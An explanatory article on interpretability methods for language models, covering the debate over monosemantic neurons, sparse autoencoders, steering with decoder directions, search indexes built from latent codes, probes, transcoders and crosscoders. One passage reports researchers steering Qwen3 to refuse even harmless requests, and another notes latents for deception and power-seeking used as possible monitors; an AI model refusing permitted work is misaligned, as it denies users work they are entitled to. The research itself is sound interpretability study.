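Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sends each token through a few of its many MLP blocks, called experts, and the test left one always-active expert untouched. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 models with the same allowance of 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold because larger models have many more neurons. An explanation of one prediction therefore gets longer as models grow, even if the meaning of every neuron in it is clear.

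Other researchers doubt the 90 per cent figure. Neel Nanda, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, thinks the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Cammarata says that the figure depends on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation one still examines. The latents of sparse autoencoders are also hardest to interpret when they activate weakly.

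As the blogger thezvi points out, the figure also can't be compared with the 1.7 per cent of neurons that Cammarata's project at OpenAI found interpretable in 2023. That project studied GPT-2 XL, an older model. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now estimates that about 70 per cent of that model's neurons are interpretable, based on a random sample of 500. The estimate for the same model has risen, but the tools and the standard have also changed.

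Some of the disagreement is about whether to judge a neuron by what activates it or by what it adds, the same distinction as between a latent's encoder and decoder directions. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that contributes to the answer "John" for both the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. The neuron's inputs look unrelated, but its output is the same in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less, though a neuron could still add unrelated concepts on different occasions.

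Finding neurons with clear meanings would also not show how they work together. According to Hindustan Times, Nanda worries that a neuron with an innocent meaning may do something quite different in combination with others, so understanding some of what each neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture.

Most of the evidence in this dispute concerns MLP neurons, but many sparse autoencoders work on the residual stream, whose individual values are not neuron outputs. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. She argues that the residual stream needs compression more, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If she is right, researchers could read an MLP block from its neurons but would still need a learned dictionary for the residual stream, and would still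 have difficulty finding the right one.

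## What the codes are used for, and how they compare with simpler methods

A dictionary can be useful even if it does not list the model's own features. Researchers read one entry of a code to detect a topic, add a decoder direction to change what the model writes, or store whole codes and search them. Simpler methods exist for each of these tasks and have often done as well or better in careful comparisons.

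### Reading one entry of the code

Anthropic's best-known latent responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) report it in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, where they found it in a dictionary of 34 million latents for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. Its highest values occur almost entirely on mentions of the bridge, while lower values also occur on other bridges, San Francisco landmarks and tourist attractions. The latent also responds to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.

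Another model, Claude 3 Opus, rated how well the description fitted about 1,000 examples that activated the latent. The examples with the highest values all fitted it well, so the latent is usually right when it is strongly on. These ratings don't measure how often it misses a mention of the bridge. Templeton and colleagues found misses harder to measure, because that takes an unbiased sample of texts about the bridge. As a basic check, they used the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages. In every language they show, this latent had the highest average value of all the latents. A detector built from one latent still needs a fuller test, because absorption causes such misses.

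A dictionary also lacks latents for many concepts the model can use. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60 per cent of them. Whether a concept had its own latent depended closely on how often it appeared in the training text. They estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to include one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. The code may still represent a concept that has no latent of its own by combining other latents. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

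Even a reliable latent may detect something other than what a researcher hopes. The dictionary contains latents for deception and power-seeking, but they respond to text about these subjects, and Templeton and colleagues warn that a model that knows about lying is not necessarily lying.

### Adding a decoder direction

To steer the model, Templeton and colleagues hold a latent at a chosen value c, whatever value the encoder gives it, and keep the reconstruction error in place. The activation x then becomes

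x + (c − zᵢ)dᵢ

If the latent is off, this adds c times its decoder direction. The researchers make the change at every token and let the later layers run as usual.

When researchers set the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its highest observed value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Another latent responds to errors in computer code. When they raised it on correct code, the model made up an error message. When they set it to a negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the fault.

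Interesting effects usually required setting a latent to values beyond the range seen in ordinary text. The researchers suspect this is because they changed one latent at a time, whereas several related latents would normally be active together. Values around 100 times the maximum made the model produce nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

A simpler way to get a steering direction is to subtract the average activation on texts without a property from the average on texts with it. Templeton and colleagues compared this method with steering by a latent on seven properties, using only one or two texts of each kind in most cases. Both methods worked for two properties, and only the latent worked for the other five. But they had picked these seven because steering with the latent had already succeeded, and they judged the results by eye. They expected simpler methods to do as well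 or better with more examples.

He and colleagues used their autoencoders for Qwen3 to make the model refuse requests, including harmless ones. They looked for latents that were often and strongly active on the words of a sample refusal, and report that some of these steered the model towards refusing. Their score counts any answer containing a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal, so it does not measure whether the rest of the answer made sense.

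When labelled examples are available, methods that learn from them often beat sparse autoencoders at detection and steering, according to the survey by Barez and colleagues.

### Codes as an index of texts

A search engine needs to find the documents that match a query without reading every document each time. One classic solution is an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word. In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) built such an index with latents in place of words.

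One search method starts from a retriever, a language model trained to turn queries and documents into vectors that a search engine can compare. It trains a TopK autoencoder with 32,768 latents, 16 of them active per token, on the vectors that the retriever produces for single tokens, then discards the decoder. To index a document, it adds up the codes of the document's tokens and takes the square root of each total. This gives a list of weighted latents, much like a list of words with their counts.

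The researchers rank documents with BM25, a formula from the 1990s designed for words. It gives rare terms more weight. If n of N documents contain a term, its weight is

ln((N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5))

In a collection of a million documents, a latent that is on in 1,000 of them gets a weight of 6.9, and one that is on in 400,000 gets 0.4. BM25 also limits the effect of repetition. With a common setting, a term that appears four times in a document of average length adds 1.7 times as much to the document's score as it would if it appeared once.

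The table compares each retriever's usual scoring method with the search over codes. BEIR is a collection of 15 search tasks, scored by how well the first ten results are ranked, with 1 as the best score. LIMIT is designed to make retrievers fail if they compress a whole document into one vector. The LIMIT scores are the share of relevant documents that appear in the first 20 results.

| Retriever | BEIR, usual scoring | BEIR, codes | LIMIT, usual scoring | LIMIT, codes |
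|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.415 | 0.474 | 2.7% | 51.0% |
| Nomic | 0.521 | 0.526 | Not reported | Not reported |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 0.547 | 0.500 | 85.7% | 83.2% |

Contriever and Nomic normally compare one vector per document, while GTE-ModernColBERT keeps a vector for every token. The codes also come from every token, so part of the gain for Contriever may come from keeping token-level detail rather than from the sparse code. With GTE-ModernColBERT, which already keeps that detail, the codes did worse. Ordinary BM25 on words, the oldest method, scored 0.419 on BEIR and 94.9 per cent on LIMIT, the best result on LIMIT.

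The autoencoder trained in under two hours on one GPU, without queries or examples of relevant documents. Codes from a language model without any retrieval training scored only 0.245 on BEIR, so much of the search quality comes from the retriever. The method also requires less of the dictionary than interpretability does, because a latent that mixes two of the model's features can still be useful for search as long as matching texts activate it and most other texts do not.

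### Probes on codes and probes on activations

The usual way to detect a known property is to train a probe, a small classifier, on labeled activations. A probe can also take the code as its input. The encoder computes the code from the activation, so the code can lose information but cannot add any. It can therefore help a probe only by presenting the information in a more convenient form. If one latent already tracks the property, a probe on the code might find it from a handful of examples, whereas a probe on raw activations has to learn thousands of weights.

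Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels. The tasks ranged from recognising front-page headlines to deciding whether one sentence implies another. They took the activation of the last token at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and computed its code with *Gemma Scope* autoencoders. For each task, they chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them, which classifies using a weighted sum of its inputs. For comparison, they applied logistic regression and four other standard methods to the raw activations.

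Trying many autoencoders and reporting only the best test result makes the codes look better than they are. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues chose a method for each dataset using validation data, then measured its performance on separate test data. They did this once with only the ordinary probes and once with the code probes added. With up to 1,024 training examples per task, they chose a code probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance was slightly lower than with the ordinary probes alone.

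Codes should help most when training data are poor, so the researchers reduced the training set to as few as two examples, made one class much rarer than the other, or flipped up to half the labels. The codes gained no meaningful advantage under any of these conditions. The researchers repeated the main tests on Llama-3.1-8B. In later tests by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, TopK codes also did slightly worse than raw activations.

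The code probes also did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. In a task to recognise the phrase "living room", a single latent scored 0.99 on English text, where the score is the chance of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one. When the researchers translated the test texts into French, its score fell to 0.64 because the latent does not respond to the French phrase. The Golden Gate Bridge latent, by contrast, works across languages.

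An earlier Anthropic study found a slight advantage for probes trained on codes over probes trained on activation vectors. It took the highest value of each latent, and of each number in the activation vector, over all the tokens of a text. This is a poor way to combine tokens for activation vectors, because their individual numbers have no special meaning. When Kantamneni and colleagues took each latent's maximum in this way on 60 of their datasets, the code probes' win rate against ordinary last-token probes rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. It fell to 8.7 per cent against a better baseline that learns which tokens to weight most.

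In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a similar result when they tried to detect harmful intent in prompts that differed from the training prompts. Linear probes on the activations did better than sparse autoencoders and needed little compute. Partly because of this, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, although Google DeepMind still published *Gemma Scope 2* that year.

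These experiments show that someone who has labels and wants a detector should start with a probe on the activations. They provide little evidence about whether the decoder directions are correct because, as Kantamneni and colleagues point out, even a code made of the model's true features might give a probe only a small advantage.

### Whether better reconstruction means better results

Most changes to the gate since 2023 were meant to improve reconstruction at equal L0. If reconstruction were a good guide to usefulness, newer designs should also do better on tasks.

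Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, from the first ReLU autoencoders to Matryoshka ones, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Probes on the newer designs scored slightly higher, but the difference was small compared with the spread between designs and not statistically significant. A follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, concludes that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for performance on the tasks researchers care about.

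Among the *Gemma Scope* autoencoders, a higher L0 gave better probes, while the number of latents made little difference. This comparison cannot show whether the low-L0 codes had worse directions or left out more information. Clavié and colleagues found no significant improvement in search when they replaced TopK with JumpReLU or BatchTopK.

The autoencoders in the comparison of eight designs came from *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark that measures more than reconstruction. It scores probes that use a few latents, how well descriptions fit the latents, how much absorption occurs, and how well researchers can remove knowledge or a misleading correlation by changing latents. It also includes RAVEL, which, like BeFOND's intervention test, checks whether an edit changes only the intended attribute.

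Barez and colleagues cite *SAEBench* as evidence that a better tradeoff between sparsity and accuracy does not reliably lead to better results on tasks. Which design looks best depends on the measure. They add that few published comparisons account for variation between random seeds, so some reported differences between designs could be due to chance.

### Discovering what nobody has labelled

A probe needs labels, so it can only detect concepts a researcher has already thought of. *Position* (2025) defends sparse autoencoders on this basis. In the tasks where autoencoders performed worse, the concept was known from the start. The paper argues that they are more useful for finding unknown concepts, such as an unsuspected bias in a model's outputs or a new predictor of a health outcome, and it surveys recent successes of this kind.

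Kantamneni and colleagues had two such successes. In one, a latent that responded to ungrammatical sentences often differed from the labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical English. Many of the sentences where they differed were ungrammatical, although CoLA labelled them as correct. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, the majority vote of three language models differed from 25 per cent of the labels. Where the vote and the label differed, the latent matched the vote considerably more often than an ordinary probe did. A classifier built on one latent presumably has little capacity to fit wrong labels.

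The other case was a dataset of texts written by humans and by AI. One latent separated the two groups well, with a score of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space, so a classifier could do well without learning anything about AI writing.

In both cases the researchers then found the same problem without an autoencoder. An ordinary probe also picked out mislabelled sentences in CoLA, and a probe for AI writing, run over 2.8 million tokens of other text, responded most strongly to punctuation. This weakens the claim that the discoveries needed an autoencoder. But the researchers knew what to look for by then, and both probes needed a labelled dataset. An ordinary probe also gives only one direction for the whole task, whereas latents can separate several patterns that each help to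 predict the label.

Earlier studies also offer some support. Kantamneni and colleagues mention one that used latents to find misaligned features in a preference model, which scores answers by how much people would like them. In another, when labelled data were scarce, switching off latents was more effective than other methods at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. Each study examined one case in detail, and their comparisons with other methods varied in rigour.

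A researcher who uses a dictionary for discovery also depends on the descriptions of its latents, which can be wrong. In the tests by Kantamneni and colleagues, one latent identified Italian places with a score of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Someone searching the descriptions for Italy would have missed it. Dictionaries are also incomplete, so failing to find a latent for some bias does not show that the model lacks the bias.

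### Transcoders predict a layer's output

A sparse autoencoder describes activations at one point in the model but does not show how a layer turns its input into its output. Suppose a neuron in an MLP block computes ReLU(a + b − 1), where a and b are features that are each 0 or 1, so the neuron is on only when both are present. An autoencoder trained on the block's input might have a latent for each feature, and another trained on its output might have a latent for the combination. But the effect of a on the output depends on b, so no single number describes the link between the latent for a and the latent for the combination.

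A transcoder keeps the encoder, gate and code but trains the decoder to predict the block's output y from its input x:

z = gate(W_enc x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec

The loss is the squared error ‖y − ŷ‖² plus a sparsity penalty. In the example, one latent can read a + b with a bias of −1 and write the block's output. The latent's encoder direction shows what the computation responds to, and its decoder direction shows what the computation produces.

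A ReLU MLP block already has this form, so a transcoder could copy the block's neurons and have no error. As with autoencoders, the sparsity penalty is meant to prevent this.

Dunefsky and colleagues proposed transcoders for this purpose in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. A survey by Barez and colleagues says that Dunefsky's results and a comparison by Paulo and colleagues (2025) show transcoders to be at least as good as autoencoders, and it recommends transcoders for studying MLP blocks.

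Transcoders also make it easier to connect latents in different layers. If a latent with value z and decoder direction d writes to the residual stream, and a later latent reads along encoder direction e, the first contributes z(e · d) to the second's pre-activation, apart from any rescaling between layers. The product e · d does not depend on the text, so a researcher can calculate it once from the weights. This covers only the direct path, since attention can also move the contribution to another token, and the contribution can change the outputs of blocks in between.

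### Tracing circuits with cross-layer transcoders

When each layer has its own transcoder, information that several layers pass along may need a new latent in each. Ameisen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic instead used cross-layer transcoders. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer but has a separate decoder direction for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The predicted output of an MLP block is the sum of contributions from latents in its own and all earlier layers.

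Replacing every MLP block with these predictions gives a version of the model made largely of latents. In an 18-layer model, this version's most likely next token matched the original's on only about half of the test prompts. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore keep the original model's attention patterns and the factors it uses to rescale activations, and add an error term at each layer so that the output matches the original exactly on that prompt.

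It is also nearly linear, so the researchers can calculate how much each latent contributes to each later latent and to the output. In a method called circuit tracing, they draw these contributions as a graph from the prompt to the predicted token. The exact match comes partly from the error terms and the copied attention patterns, so the graph does not explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. Barez and colleagues add that the copied scaling factors are no longer right if a researcher changes a latent in a way that would have made the original model rescale its activations differently.

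Cross-layer transcoders take a lot of compute to train because the number of decoder matrices grows with the square of the number of layers. For L layers, they need (L + 3)/4 times as many weights as separate transcoders with the same number of latents, or about five times as many for 18 layers. Barez and colleagues put the time to train cross-layer transcoders for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model at about 3,844 hours on H100 GPUs, and they know of only a few studies that have used the method.

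### Crosscoders rebuild several layers from one code

When the residual stream carries a feature through many layers, separate autoencoders may each learn a latent for it. A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2024, computes one code from several layers at once and rebuilds each layer from it:

z = ReLU(W_enc¹x¹ + … + W_encᴸxᴸ + b_enc)

x̂ˡ = W_decˡz + b_decˡ for each layer l

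Each latent in a crosscoder has one value but a separate decoder direction for each layer. The length of each direction shows how strongly the latent contributes to that layer. If the lengths in four layers are 0, 1, 1 and 0.2, the latent contributes nothing to the first layer, strongly to the next two, and weakly to the last. The directions can also point different ways, so a crosscoder can track a feature that the model represents differently at different depths.

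The sparsity penalty multiplies each latent's value by the sum of its decoder lengths across layers. A latent with value 1 and a decoder length of 1 in each of three layers adds a penalty of 3λ, the same as three separate latents would, one per layer. Sharing one latent across layers therefore reduces the number of latents but does not lower the penalty.

Researchers can also train a crosscoder on the activations of two models instead of several layers, for example to compare a model before and after further training. If a latent's decoder vector is long for one model and close to zero for the other, the latent may represent something found in only one of them. This needs testing, because the sparsity penalty can also push a small contribution to zero.

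### Codes made of words

In all these designs the code is a list of numbers, and a person or another model has to work out what each entry means. In May 2026 Anthropic presented natural language autoencoders, in which the code is text. The encoder describes an activation in words, and the decoder tries to rebuild the activation from the description.

Reconstruction is again the check, but a low error does not show that the decoder uses the words in their ordinary sense. An encoder and decoder trained together could in principle come to rely on wording that means something different to a human reader, so the description needs the same kind of independent test as a latent's label.
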